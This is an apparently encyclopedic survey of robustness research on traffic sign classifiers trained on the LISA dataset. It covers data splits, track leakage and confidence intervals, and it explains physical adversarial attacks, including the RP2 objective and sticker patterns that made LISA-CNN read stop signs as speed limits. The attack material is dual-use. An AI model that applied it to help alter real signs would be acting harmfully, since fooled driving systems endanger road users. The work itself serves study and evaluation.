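# Robustness of traffic sign classifiers trained on the LISA dataset

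## The LISA dataset and the networks trained on it

The LISA Traffic Sign Dataset is a collection of road images from California in which researchers at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) marked the traffic signs and labeled them by type. It came out in 2012 and is named after the university's Laboratory for Intelligent and Safe Automobiles. Researchers use it to train image classifiers, programs that take a picture of a sign and return a label such as "stop" or "speed limit 35". After a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign made one small classifier, LISA-CNN, label it as a speed limit sign, LISA-CNN became a standard target in research on how classifiers fail. Robustness is the extent to which a classifier still gives correct labels when images differ from its training images, whether because of weather, a new camera or stickers added to a sign.

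### From a camera image to a sign

Traffic sign recognition is the task of finding a sign in a camera image and determining which sign it is. *Vision-Based Traffic Sign Detection and Analysis for Intelligent Driver Assistance Systems* (Møgelmose, Trivedi and Moeslund, 2012), which introduced LISA, divides the task into detection and classification. A detector searches the full road image and draws a box around each sign. It often supplies a rough category too, since shape and colour are enough to distinguish a red octagon from a yellow diamond. Software then cuts out the box, resizes the crop to a fixed number of pixels and passes it to the classifier, which picks one class from a fixed list. If that list has no class for "not a sign", the classifier will label a mailbox as a sign when the detector sends it one.

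The last step combines frames. A car films the same sign many times as it approaches, and the frames that show one physical sign form a track. Many systems accept a candidate only if it appears in several consecutive frames, because a candidate that appears once is usually noise. Some also predict where the sign should appear next and discard candidates too far from that position. Labels can also be combined across frames. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) expect a self-driving car to classify frames only at a regular interval (they used every tenth frame) and take a majority vote.

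The classifier comes between the detector and the vote. One wrong label may be outvoted, and even a perfect classifier cannot label a sign that the detector missed. Most published results on LISA-CNN concern only the classifier. In their main experiments, Eykholt and colleagues cropped every image by hand instead of using a detector.

### Why and how UCSD built the dataset

Before 2012, researchers had no public image dataset of American traffic signs. The available datasets came from Germany, Belgium, Sweden and other places that follow the Vienna Convention, a treaty that assigns circles to prohibitions and triangles to warnings. Møgelmose and colleagues surveyed 41 recent detection papers and found two on American signs, both covering only speed limits. Results from Europe do not carry over easily because most American signs look different. *Detection of U.S. Traffic Signs* (Møgelmose,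 Liu and Trivedi, 2015) points out that the stop sign looks the same under both systems, but most American signs apart from the yellow warning diamonds are white rectangles of varying proportions, and many use only text.

The fullest account of the filming is *Traffic sign detection using computer vision* (Møgelmose, 2012), a master's thesis by the dataset's main author. It describes several hours of driving around California, mostly in San Diego, with several vehicles and cameras. Much of the footage is greyscale, so a classifier trained on LISA cannot depend on red to identify a stop sign. That footage is greyscale because it came from the laboratory's newest car, an Audi A8 with sensors fitted by Audi. Møgelmose defends this as realistic, since carmakers often install cheap greyscale cameras for jobs such as lane detection.

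Møgelmose cut the videos into tracks, then took at most 30 evenly spaced frames from each track, at least five frames apart. This limit kept the dataset from filling with near-copies when the car waited a long time at one sign. For every sign in a chosen frame, Møgelmose recorded the type, the corners of a box around it, whether it was partly hidden, and whether it belonged to a side road. Even with this spacing, up to 30 images can show the same physical sign, so images of one sign can end up in both the training and test sets when researchers divide the images at random.

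According to UCSD's download page, *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset*, the finished dataset has 47 sign types and 7,855 annotations on 6,610 frames. The signs range from 6×6 to 167×168 pixels, and the frames from 640×480 to 1024×522. Later papers sometimes confuse annotations with frames, but there are fewer frames because one frame can hold several signs. *Evaluating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classification* (Tadessa, Iyangar and Chowdhury, 2025), for example, reports over 7,800 annotated frames.

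The 47 types are very unequal. Stop signs make up 23% of all annotations, and the three commonest types almost half. Eight types have fewer than ten images each, and two of them ("intersection" and "speed limit 55") have two. These are the 17 commonest labels in Møgelmose's count:

| Label | Images | Label | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1,821 | Lane ends | 210 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 1,085 | Stop ahead | 168 |
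| Signal ahead | 925 | Speed limit 45 | 141 |
| Speed limit 35 | 538 | Speed limit 30 | 140 |
| Speed limit 25 | 349 | School | 133 |
| Keep right | 331 | Speed limit, number unreadable | 132 |
| Added lane | 294 | School speed limit 25 | 105 |
| Merge | 266 | Turn right | 92 |
| Yield | 236 | | |

In 2015 the San Diego group published an extension, filmed in and around the city in spring 2014 with one colour camera at 1280×960 pixels. It adds 6,094 annotations on 5,638 images and includes its videos and a separate test set for tracking, in which every frame is annotated. UCSD also promised videos for the original dataset on its web page, but Møgelmose and colleagues listed them in 2015 as existing and "not public". Research on LISA-CNN uses the original images.

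Neither part contains much bad weather, although Tadessa and colleagues credit LISA with variations in weather. The people who filmed it write that both sets "suffer from the magnificent sunny Californian weather" and that anyone interested in adverse conditions should look elsewhere. A high score on LISA test images therefore mostly reflects performance on dry roads in Southern California.

### LISA-CNN, layer by layer

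Eykholt and colleagues built LISA-CNN as a target for attacks. They took its design from CleverHans, a software library for testing models against attacks, and describe it as three convolutional layers followed by one fully connected layer. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over the image and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. The network in CleverHans' *mnist tutorial* on handwritten digits has the same arrangement of layers, and its size matches published figures for LISA-CNN, so it is very probably the same design.

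The input is a colour crop of 32×32 pixels. Resizing enlarges the smallest LISA signs about 28-fold in area and throws away some 96% of the pixels in the largest. The crop then passes through these steps:

1. The first layer applies 64 filters of 8×8 pixels, moving two pixels at a time, and produces a 16×16 grid of responses for each filter.
2. The second applies 128 filters of 6×6, again in steps of two, which leaves a 6×6 grid.
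3. The third applies 128 filters of 5×5 in steps of one, which leaves a 2×2 grid, or 512 numbers in all.
4. The fully connected layer computes a weighted sum of those 512 numbers for each class, and a final function (softmax) turns the sums into confidences that add up to one.

After each convolution, the network sets negative values to zero. With 16 classes, it has about 725,000 adjustable weights, nearly all of them in the second and third layers. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) report 0.73 million in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, compared with 11.18 million for ResNet18, a common general-purpose image network. By the third layer, each position in the grid depends on almost the entire crop, so a change in one corner of a sign can affect everything the last layer receives.

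Because the rare types have few images, most researchers train only on the common ones. Eykholt and colleagues kept the 17 most common types and reported a clean accuracy of 91% (the share of unaltered test images classified correctly). Most later work, including *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (2024), uses 16 classes. *BlurNet* (2019) uses 18 and attributes that number to Eykholt and colleagues.

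Even the versions with 16 classes differ. The one that Pavlitska and colleagues used has 6,834 images. It almost certainly consists of the 17 most common labels without the speed limit signs whose numbers are unreadable, because the 17 labels in the table above total 6,966 images and removing the 132 unreadable signs leaves exactly 6,834. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) used the 16 signs with the best image quality, partly to avoid extreme blur. Their version has 3,509 training and 1,148 validation images, in total about two thirds as many as the version Pavlitska and colleagues used.

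The same network does much better on these smaller sets. Wu and colleagues reached 98.69% accuracy and Pavlitska and colleagues 99.71%. Dropping the unreadable signs can explain only part of the improvement over the original LISA-CNN's 91%. Those signs make up under 2% of the 17-class images, so even if the original network got every one of them wrong, its error rate without them would still be about 7%. The rest of the improvement presumably comes from how each team trained the network and split the images. Published attacks on "LISA-CNN" therefore target networks with the same architecture but different weights, and percentages from different papers are not directly comparable.

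Training on all 47 types is harder. Tadessa and colleagues did so with their own similar network, which has three convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and a 128×128-pixel input. Its clean accuracy was 84.93%.

### The German benchmark

The dataset usually paired with LISA is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), created for a competition in 2011. It has 51,839 images in 43 classes, more than six times the number of annotations in LISA. Each image shows a single sign with little background, so the dataset suits classification but not detection.

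Researchers who test an attack or a defence on LISA often repeat the test on GTSRB, a dataset of German signs, to see whether the result depends on one set of signs. Eykholt and colleagues trained a second network, GTSRB-CNN, for this purpose, and its clean accuracy was 95.7%. They attacked stop signs but had no German ones to put stickers on, so they replaced the stop signs in GTSRB with American ones from LISA.

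For years researchers trained each network only on its own dataset, so nobody could tell whether a weakness came from the architecture or the images. Pavlitska and colleagues trained every network on both LISA and GTSRB. LISA-CNN, a small network, reached 98.13% accuracy on clean GTSRB images, slightly below ResNet18's 99.18%. Under attack, however, it was the easiest to fool of the eight networks they compared, which is a reason for caution about applying results from LISA-CNN to other models. In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) trained VGG-16, an older and much larger network, and got 97.6% on LISA and over 99% on GTSRB.

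### Two ways to be brittle

A network with 99% clean accuracy can still fail on the road in two quite different ways.

Natural distribution shift is a difference, not designed to cause errors, between the images a model was trained on and those it classifies in use. For example, a stop sign half covered in snow is common in Minnesota but unlike anything recorded in San Diego. Faded paint, a bent post or a low sun can also cause such a shift. To measure robustness to natural shift, a tester collects or simulates images under the new condition and counts the errors. The result is an average over that condition, and its accuracy depends on how well the sample represents the condition.

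An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image that an attacker has searched for to make the model err. Given a classifier *f* and an image *x* with correct label *y*, the attacker looks for a change *δ*, within some limit on its size or place, such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*. The stickers on the stop sign are an example. A computer calculated their position and appearance, and random stickers of the same area would probably be far less effective. Robustness to adversarial perturbations is measured by the worst case within the limit. This measurement depends on how well the attacker searched, and a failed search does not prove that no harmful change exists.

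A physical perturbation alters the sign or the light falling on it, while a digital one alters pixels in a stored image. This distinction is separate from whether the perturbation is adversarial. Mud on a sign is physical but not adversarial, and much of the early research on adversarial perturbations used digital changes that no camera would have recorded.

### What the attacker knows and wants

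In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. That makes the search easy, because the attacker can compute the gradient, which gives for every pixel the direction of change that most increases the model's error. The fast gradient sign method takes one step in that direction:

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ *J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*))

Here *J* is the loss, the measure of error that training is designed to reduce, *θ* stands for the weights, and *ε* is the amount by which each pixel value changes. Projected gradient descent repeats smaller steps of the same kind while keeping each pixel within *ε* of its original value. Tadessa and colleagues tested both attacks on their 47-class network. With *ε* at 0.10, one step cut accuracy from 84.93% to 17.26%, and ten smaller steps cut it to 5.19%. Both results are below the roughly 23% that a program would score by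 answering "stop" to every image.

A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge. Typically the attacker can submit images, observe the labels or confidences returned, and adjust the perturbation by trial and error. A transfer attack needs even less access to the target. The attacker trains or downloads a different model, runs a white-box attack on it, and reuses the result, hoping that both models share the weakness. These two settings seem more plausible for an attack on a real car, since manufacturers do not publish their models' weights. Eykholt and colleagues nevertheless used a white-box attack, arguing that an attacker could reverse-engineer a close copy of a car's model and that defenders should prepare for the strongest opponent. They left black-box use of their method as an open question.

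Attackers also differ in what they count as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong class. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong class that the attacker chose in advance, so the targeted success rate can't exceed the untargeted rate for the same images. Eykholt and colleagues altered the arrow on a right-turn sign, with "stop" as the chosen class. The model classified 11 of 15 photographs as "stop" and misclassified the other four as something else, so the targeted success rate was 73% and the untargeted rate was 100%.

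Papers differ in which images they count when calculating the attack success rate. Eykholt and colleagues count only images that the model classified correctly before the stickers were added, since earlier errors are not evidence of the stickers' effect. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 clean photographs right, and the stickers turn 72 of those 90 into the attacker's class. The attack success rate is then 72 out of 90, or 80%. Pavlitska and colleagues divide by all the altered images, which gives 72% in this example if none of the other ten ends up in the attacker's class.

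## Setting a clean baseline that can be trusted

Robustness tests compare a network's accuracy on altered images with its accuracy on unaltered ones, so an inflated score on the unaltered images distorts every later result. Suppose a classifier gets 99% of its test images right because its training images showed the same physical signs, but would get only 90% right on new signs. A tester who puts stickers on a new stop sign and measures 80% accuracy may blame the stickers for the whole 19-point drop, when 9 of those points come from the sign being new.

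### Why frames of one sign must stay together

This mistake is easy to make with LISA because the dataset holds up to 30 frames from each track, and those frames can be very similar. The sample annotation lines in Møgelmose's thesis include three successive images of one yield sign, taken five video frames apart, with boxes of 33×28, 33×28 and 33×29 pixels. The sign moved 17 pixels sideways between the first and the last. The three crops should be nearly identical once resized to 32×32.

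If one frame of a sign is in the training set and another frame of the same sign is in the test set, the network can classify the second correctly by matching details particular to that sign, such as its tilt or the tree behind it. The test then measures how well the network memorized signs from training instead of how well it performs on new ones. This is track leakage, a form of data leakage, in which information from the test set reaches the model during training.

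A random split makes track leakage almost certain. Suppose a tester randomly assigns 80% of the images to training and 20% to testing. For a test image from a track of five, the chance that the other four images are also in the test set is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The remaining 99.8% of such test images have at least one near-copy in the training set.

Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) explain in *Man vs. Computer* that they split the images of the German benchmark GTSRB at random but kept all images of one physical sign in the same set, because the sets would not otherwise be statistically independent. They also kept only one track per physical sign. They criticise an earlier study of some 36,000 Spanish sign images because its random split preserved only the class proportions, which left it unclear whether the training and test sets were independent.

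### What LISA's own tools and users do

UCSD distributes LISA with Python tools, including Møgelmose's *splitAnnotationFiles.py*, which randomly divides the annotation file into two parts. The user can choose the ratio and restrict the split to one type of sign, but Møgelmose describes no option for keeping annotations from the same track in the same part. A better split is still possible because every annotation includes its source video, frame number and track.

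Some converted versions of LISA lose the information needed to reconstruct the tracks. A script by Kramer (2017), for example, crops each sign to 32×32 pixels and saves only the pixels and a class number. The script also widens the crop around small signs to 32 pixels. A sign 6 pixels across then fills less than 4% of its image, and the rest is scenery, much of which also appears in neighbouring frames.

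Published studies describe their splits only briefly. Eykholt and colleagues report LISA-CNN's 91% "on the test set" but do not explain how they chose that set. Tadessa and colleagues preserved the class proportions, a safeguard that Stallkamp and colleagues found insufficient. Wu and colleagues give the sizes of their training and validation sets. None of these three descriptions mentions tracks. This omission does not prove leakage, but the supplied tool, or any ordinary random split, would produce it.

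Møgelmose's own experiment used the random tool, and leakage may have affected its conclusion. The thesis compares a detector trained on real LISA images with one trained on synthetic images, made by distorting drawings of signs. Each was trained on 1,218 images of stop signs. The detector trained on real images found 73.8% of 103 test signs, and the one trained on synthetic images found 17.5%. Unlike the synthetic images, the real training images probably included other frames of the test signs. This overlap may account for some of the gap between the detectors, but probably not all of it.

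### How much leakage can add

None of these LISA studies compares a random split with a split by track, so they cannot show how much leakage raises the score. Experiments on other data suggest the effect ranges from modest to very large.

- *Separating colour from lighting.* *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) tests a network that separates a surface's colour from the light on it. One of its quality scores, in decibels (higher is better), was 17.65 with a random split, 17.28 when the test frames came from a later part of the same scenes, and 16.16 when whole scenes were new. Splitting by time therefore removed only a quarter of the inflation.
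- *Finding objects on the road.* *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) starts from a clean split of driving images and adds leaked images in steps. Each of the first two steps raised mean average precision (mAP, a score from 0 to 100 for how completely and accurately a model finds objects) by more than 12%. Once the split already leaked, further steps added at most 5%.
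- *Drawing road maps.* *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) examines models that draw a local map from a car's sensors. In nuScenes, a common driving dataset, over 80% of validation and test samples lay within 5 metres of a training sample. On splits with separate locations, some methods lost more than 45 mAP points, and some conclusions about which designs work best changed.

The second result matters most for LISA. If a little leakage causes most of the inflation in scores, a tester can't fix a random split by removing a few obvious duplicates. The third result shows that leakage can also change which of two models looks better, so it may not raise every score equally. However, none of the three experiments used cropped signs, and a sign looks much the same at every location, so a sign classifier's score may drop less than a mapping model's when the leakage is removed.

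Engineers at carmakers make the same mistake. In interviews for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), one practitioner described pooling images from several vehicles and splitting them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation. Four others gave similar reasons for leakage. Another blamed constant re-splitting, because eventually every image has been used for training.

### Splitting LISA by track

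A tester can build a sounder split from the annotation file in a few steps:

1. Group all annotations that share an origin track. A track named after a stop sign may also show other signs, and these should stay in the same group.
2. Merge tracks from the same source video whose frame numbers overlap or nearly do, since one sign may appear in both.
3. Assign whole groups to training, validation or test, and adjust the assignment until each class has enough physical signs in every set.
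4. Search for near-copies across the sets. A perceptual hash, a short code that barely changes between images that look alike, can do this automatically. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes its use for finding leakage in two driving datasets.
5. Make every design decision on the validation set, and run the test set once at the end.

The fourth step is needed because a car may have passed the same sign on two drives, and the two tracks then have different names. *Deep Learning for Large-Scale Traffic-Sign Detection and Recognition* (2019) used location data to solve this problem for a Slovenian dataset. It clustered images taken within 50 metres of each other and put each cluster entirely in either the training set or the test set, while reserving a quarter of every category for testing. LISA's annotation file has no location column, so a tester has to rely on image similarity.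 Keeping whole source videos together would be safer, but would make it harder to balance the classes.

A strict split leaves fewer independent groups, so the score depends more on which signs are in the test set. Repeating the whole procedure with several different assignments of tracks shows how large that effect is.

### Rare signs and the choice of classes

Overall accuracy depends mostly on the common signs. In LISA, 23 of the 47 classes have fewer than 50 images each. Together they contain 445 images, or 5.7% of the dataset. A network that misclassified all 445 and classified every other image correctly would have an accuracy of 94.3%.

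The 84.93% accuracy that Tadessa and colleagues report for all 47 classes is therefore hard to interpret without a score for each class. The 30 least common classes make up 11.3% of the images. The network could have misclassified every image in those classes and still reached 84.93% by getting about 96% of the rest right, or it could have spread its errors evenly across all 47 classes.

Balanced accuracy exposes such failures. It is the average of the accuracies for each class, so two images of an "intersection" sign count as much as 1,821 stop signs. The imaginary network with 94.3% overall accuracy would have a balanced accuracy of 51%, because it succeeds on only 24 of the 47 classes. The drawback is noise, since one error on a class with two test images lowers that class's accuracy by 50 percentage points. The number of test images should therefore appear beside each class's score.

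Keeping only the usual 16 classes avoids the problem, and *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) and *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) both mention better performance as a benefit. Some of that improvement comes from making the task easier. The 16 most common readable labels include ordinary speed limits of 25, 30, 35 and 45 but leave out 15, 40, 50, 55 and 65. A car will still encounter a "speed limit 40" sign, and the network will have to misclassify it as one of the 16. Clean accuracy doesn't include that error because the test set contains no such signs.

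Even with 16 classes, a network can have high overall accuracy while failing completely on one of them. The rarest class, "turn right", has 92 of the 6,834 images, so a network that misclassified every "turn right" sign and nothing else would still have an accuracy of 98.65%.

Splitting by track makes the shortage of rare signs more visible. At up to 30 images a track, those 92 images could come from as few as four physical signs. A class with only one track cannot appear in both the training and test sets. Stallkamp and colleagues dropped every class with fewer than nine tracks from GTSRB. A similar rule for LISA would be easier to defend than a cut-off based on the number of images.

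### How much 40 stop signs can prove

The final test can be much smaller than the validation set. Wu and colleagues report 98.69% accuracy on 1,148 validation images, or 15 errors, but they compared their defence against stickers with older defences on only 40 stop signs from those images. The undefended network classified all 40 correctly before any attack.

Researchers normally use a validation set to choose between versions of a model, which makes the score on that set slightly optimistic. Wu and colleagues describe no separate test set for the full 16-class task. Their 40 attack images also come from the validation set, so they do not independently check the 98.69% score.

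The larger problem is the number 40. A perfect score on a small sample doesn't mean that the true success rate is 100%. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The simplest textbook formula fails here, because it gives an interval of zero width whenever every answer is right. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed share *p* among *n* independent images, its two ends are

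[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. When every image is right, the upper end is 100% and the lower end simplifies to *n*/(*n* + 3.84). For 40 out of 40 that is 40/43.84, or about 91%. A network that misreads one stop sign in eleven could thus plausibly produce the perfect score that Wu and colleagues observed.

The table applies the formula to four clean results. The counts of 1,133 and 180 follow from the published percentages.

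| Clean result | Correct | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, all 16 classes | 1,133 of 1,148 | 97.9% to 99.2% |
| Wu and colleagues, stop signs | 40 of 40 | 91.2% to 100% |
| Eykholt and colleagues, LISA-CNN, a clean sign from 15 positions | 15 of 15 | 79.6% to 100% |
| Eykholt and colleagues, GTSRB-CNN, their own stop sign photographs | 180 of 181 | 96.9% to 99.9% |

To put the lower end at 99%, a tester would need 381 independent stop signs without a single error.

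All these intervals are too narrow, because the formula assumes independent images. Frames of one sign tend to succeed or fail together. For example, a branch that covers half the sign in one frame probably does so in most of them. Wu and colleagues do not say how many physical signs their 40 images show. If there were eight signs with five images each, and the five always succeeded or failed together, the test would amount to eight observations and the lower end of the interval would drop from 91% to 68%. If the five were only loosely related, the lower end would fall between those values. The 15 positions are an extreme case, because photographs of one sign show how well the network handles changes of viewpoint on that sign but very little about its performance on other signs.

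A tester with track labels can allow for this by resampling. The tester randomly draws as many tracks as the original test set contains, with replacement, computes the accuracy, and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. If the classifier makes no errors, every resample gives 100%, so it is safer to use the Wilson formula with *n* set to the number of physical signs.

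*Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* tests a LISA-trained network on images from Google Street View. If those signs come from other places than LISA's, the training and test images share no tracks. But the cameras also differ, so a drop in accuracy would reflect both the unfamiliar signs and the change of camera.

### The American stop signs in a German network

A clean score can mislead even when the split is sound, if the images of one class differ from the others in something besides the sign. GTSRB-CNN has this flaw because Eykholt and colleagues replaced the German stop signs in its training, validation and test sets with American ones from LISA. The two kinds of stop sign look alike, but Stallkamp and colleagues recorded all of GTSRB with one colour camera, while LISA's images come from several cameras and many are greyscale.

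In the training set, the stop signs were the only images with LISA's greyscale, sharpness or compression, and none of them came from the German camera. The network could therefore lower its training error by labelling any image that didn't come from the German camera as a stop sign, without using the red octagon or the lettering. This is an inference, since Eykholt and colleagues report no test for such a shortcut. The test set has the same flaw, so the shortcut would raise the clean accuracy on stop signs instead of exposing the problem.

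GTSRB-CNN correctly classified 99.4% of the 181 stop sign photographs taken by Eykholt and colleagues, but this does not show that it recognises stop signs from any camera. A network using the shortcut would do equally well, because those photographs did not come from the German camera either. When the researchers put stickers on a stop sign, the network gave most of the photographs another label, although the camera was still not the German one. Camera traces alone therefore cannot have determined the label, but they may have contributed to it.

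Two simple experiments would measure that contribution. One is to photograph other signs, such as speed limits, with the camera used for the 181 stop signs and count how many the network classifies as stop signs. The other is to convert the German test images to greyscale and count the same error. If the number of false stop signs rises sharply in either test, the network has learned to associate camera characteristics with stop signs.

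LISA may contain a weaker version of the problem. If one car's greyscale camera filmed most of the signs of some type, greyscale becomes a clue to that type. A tester can check for this by counting the images of each class from each source video. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) takes a similar precaution with a French dataset of railway signals, keeping each of the 400 sequences whole and balancing both the classes and the physical types of signal between the training and test sets. But balancing the two sets does not remove a link between camera and class that runs through the whole dataset. To remove it, a tester can add images of the same class from other cameras or convert every image to greyscale before training.

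### What a baseline report must state

- the classes kept, the rule for choosing them, and any images removed for blur or poor quality
- the unit of the split (image, track, source video or location) and the result of a search for near-copies
- the numbers of images and of physical signs per class in the training, validation and test sets
- which set produced the published accuracy, and whether the researchers also used it to choose the model
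- overall accuracy, balanced accuracy and the accuracy for each class
- an interval that allows for several images of one sign, especially for the small set used in attacks
- the cameras and datasets behind each class, including any substituted images
- the crop margin, the image size, and the variation in accuracy over several splits and training runs

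## Testing stickers and posters over distance and angle

A tester with a reliable baseline on unaltered signs can alter a sign, photograph it from several positions and count the wrong labels. It is harder to tell what caused the errors, because a classifier can also mislabel an unaltered sign that fills few pixels at a distance or looks squashed from the side.

### What the camera records at 40 and 250 feet

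The image of a flat sign is roughly

*w* = *f* · *W* · cos *θ* / *d*

pixels wide. Here *W* is the sign's real width, *d* its distance from the camera, *θ* the angle away from a head-on view, and *f* the camera's focal length expressed in pixels. Eykholt and colleagues used a stop sign 76 cm across. The table assumes a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and doubling that would double every width.

| Distance | Width head-on | Width at 60° | Effect of resizing the head-on view to 32 pixels |
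|---|---|---|---|
| 5 feet | 499 pixels | 249 pixels | shrinks it 16-fold |
| 10 feet | 249 | 125 | shrinks it 8-fold |
| 40 feet | 62 | 31 | halves it |
| 78 feet | 32 | 16 | none |
| 150 feet | 17 | 8 | doubles it |
| 250 feet | 10 | 5 | triples it |

Within about 78 feet, the camera records more detail than LISA-CNN's 32×32 input can hold, and resizing discards the excess. Beyond that distance, resizing has to fill in pixels the camera didn't record. At 250 feet, it expands a square crop around the sign from about 100 recorded pixels to the 1,024 the network receives. A sticker one eighth as wide as the sign covers four of the 32 input columns in any close view, but at 250 feet it is little more than one recorded pixel wide and blends into its surroundings.

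Viewing a sign at 60° halves its apparent width but doesn't change its height. If the software stretches the crop to a square, the sign regains its proportions but has half the horizontal detail. Stretching does not correct perspective. At 5 feet and 60°, one side of the sign is about 1.2 metres from the camera and the other about 1.9 metres, so the near side looks roughly one and a half times as tall as the far side. At 40 feet, the difference in height is under 6%.

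Testing at 40 feet or less shows how angle, cropping and light affect a classifier, but little about the effect of lower resolution at long range.

### The objective of RP2, term by term

Eykholt and colleagues call their attack Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. It is a search for one pattern that makes the classifier return a chosen wrong class from many viewpoints. They start from the usual targeted attack on a single stored image, which looks for the change *δ* that minimises

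*λ* ‖*δ*‖ₚ + *J*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *t*)

Here *f* is the classifier, *x* the image and *t* the class the attacker wants. The loss *J* here measures how far the classifier's output is from *t* instead of from the correct class, so the attacker tries to lower it. The full RP2 objective adds three things to this formula:

*λ* ‖*M* · *δ*‖ₚ + NPS + average over *xᵢ* of *J*(*f*(*xᵢ* + *Tᵢ*(*M* · *δ*)), *t*)

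The mask *M* is a grid of zeros and ones the size of the classifier's input. Multiplying a change to the image by *M* erases any part of it outside the permitted area. Digital attacks often alter the background too, which an attacker can't do on a real road, so the mask confines the change to the face of the sign. A smaller mask can confine it to shapes that resemble graffiti.

The first term is a penalty on size. A larger *λ* leads to a fainter pattern, even if the classifier is then less confident in the wrong class. The subscript *p* sets how the formula measures size. With *p* = 1 the search tends to make large changes to a few pixels, and with *p* = 2 it tends to make small changes to many. Eykholt and colleagues found that the position of the mask affects success, and they suggest that a sign has strong and weak areas for the classifier.

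NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. For each colour in the pattern, the formula multiplies together its distances from all the printable colours, then adds up the results:

NPS = Σ (over colours *c* in the pattern) Π (over printable colours *q*) |*c* − *q*|

If a colour is printable, one of its distances to the printable colours is zero, so the product is zero. Suppose a printer could make only black (0) and white (1). A black pixel would add 0 × 1 = 0 to the score, and a mid-grey pixel would add 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

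The last term makes the pattern work from more than one position. Each *xᵢ* is a different view of the sign. Some views are real photographs from different distances, at different angles and in different light, and others are synthetic versions with random crops, changed brightness or geometric distortion. The function *Tᵢ* moves the pattern in the same way as the sign, so a rotated sign carries a rotated pattern. An earlier technique, expectation over transformations, also averages over many views but generates all of them by computer. Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*, identify the real photographs as the main difference between the two methods. Eykholt and colleagues added them because synthetic changes can miss physical effects.

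A search that minimizes average loss can select a pattern that fails in some views. Suppose the loss *J* is the negative logarithm of the classifier's confidence in the target, which is the usual choice. One pattern has a loss of 0.2 (82% confidence) in 14 views and 3.0 (5% confidence) in the fifteenth, for an average of 0.39. A second pattern has a loss of 0.5 (61% confidence) in all 15 views. The search selects the first pattern because its average loss is lower, even though it fails in one view and the second succeeds in all of them. Low success at a few positions can therefore occur even when the search works as designed.

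### Fifteen positions and a drive

Eykholt and colleagues tested the finished patterns in two stages. In the lab stage they photographed each sign from 15 fixed positions, with the camera at roughly constant height:

- 5 feet, at 0°, 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°
- 10 feet, at 0°, 15° and 30°
- 15 and 20 feet, at 0° and 15°
- 25, 30 and 40 feet, at 0° only

They photographed the unaltered sign from the same positions and counted a success only where the classifier had labelled the unaltered sign correctly.

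In the drive-by stage, a smartphone fixed to a car recorded the approach to the sign on a straight road, from about 250 feet away until the car had passed it, at up to 20 mph. The sign in every tenth frame was then cropped by hand and classified. Taking every fifteenth frame instead made no significant difference. The clean and altered signs appear in separate videos, so their frames can't be paired exactly the way the lab images can.

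The drive includes the long distances that the lab stage leaves out, but its frames are probably not spread evenly over distance. At constant speed, about 69% of them would come from beyond 78 feet, where, with the focal length assumed above, the sign is narrower than the network's input. But the car's speed went as low as zero, and the camera records more frames where the car is slow or stationary. If the driver slowed down for the stop sign, as drivers usually do, close views make up a larger share of the frames than of the distance.

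### What the stickers and posters did

Eykholt and colleagues tested three alterations of a stop sign on LISA-CNN, each meant to make the classifier read it as "speed limit 45". The first was a poster of a stop sign with a faint computed pattern across its whole face. The other two were sets of stickers on a real sign, one shaped like graffiti and the other made of black and white blocks, which the researchers call camouflage art. They also made a right-turn poster with a faded arrow and, for GTSRB-CNN, a separate set of art stickers meant to produce "speed limit 80".

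| Alteration | Network | Lab: target class | Lab: any wrong class | Drive-by: target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign poster | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 (100%) | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | 10 of 15 (66.67%) | 11 of 15 | no test |
| Art stickers | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 (100%) | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Right-turn poster | LISA-CNN | 11 of 15 (73.33%) | 15 of 15 | no test |
| Art stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 12 of 15 (80%) | 13 of 15 | 87.5% |

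LISA-CNN labelled the unaltered signs correctly at all 15 positions and in every sampled frame of the drive, so viewpoint alone did not cause the errors.

Comparing the altered sign with an unaltered one doesn't show whether the computed pattern mattered or whether any stickers of that size would have had the same effect. Testing this would require photographing the sign with randomly placed stickers of equal area. Without that control, the best evidence that the pattern mattered is that the classifier gave the label the researchers had chosen in advance, "speed limit 45", 15 times out of 15 with two different alterations. Mere obstruction would be unlikely to produce that result.

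The perfect scores also don't show how close the classifier came to the right answer. With the art stickers, its confidence in "speed limit 45" averaged 72% at 15 feet and beyond, but only 47% at 5 feet. At 5 feet and 45°, it gave 37% to "speed limit 45" and 31% to "stop", so a slight change in cropping or light might have reversed the result. With the poster, its confidence in the wrong label was higher, averaging 81% at 15 feet and beyond and 74% at 5 feet.

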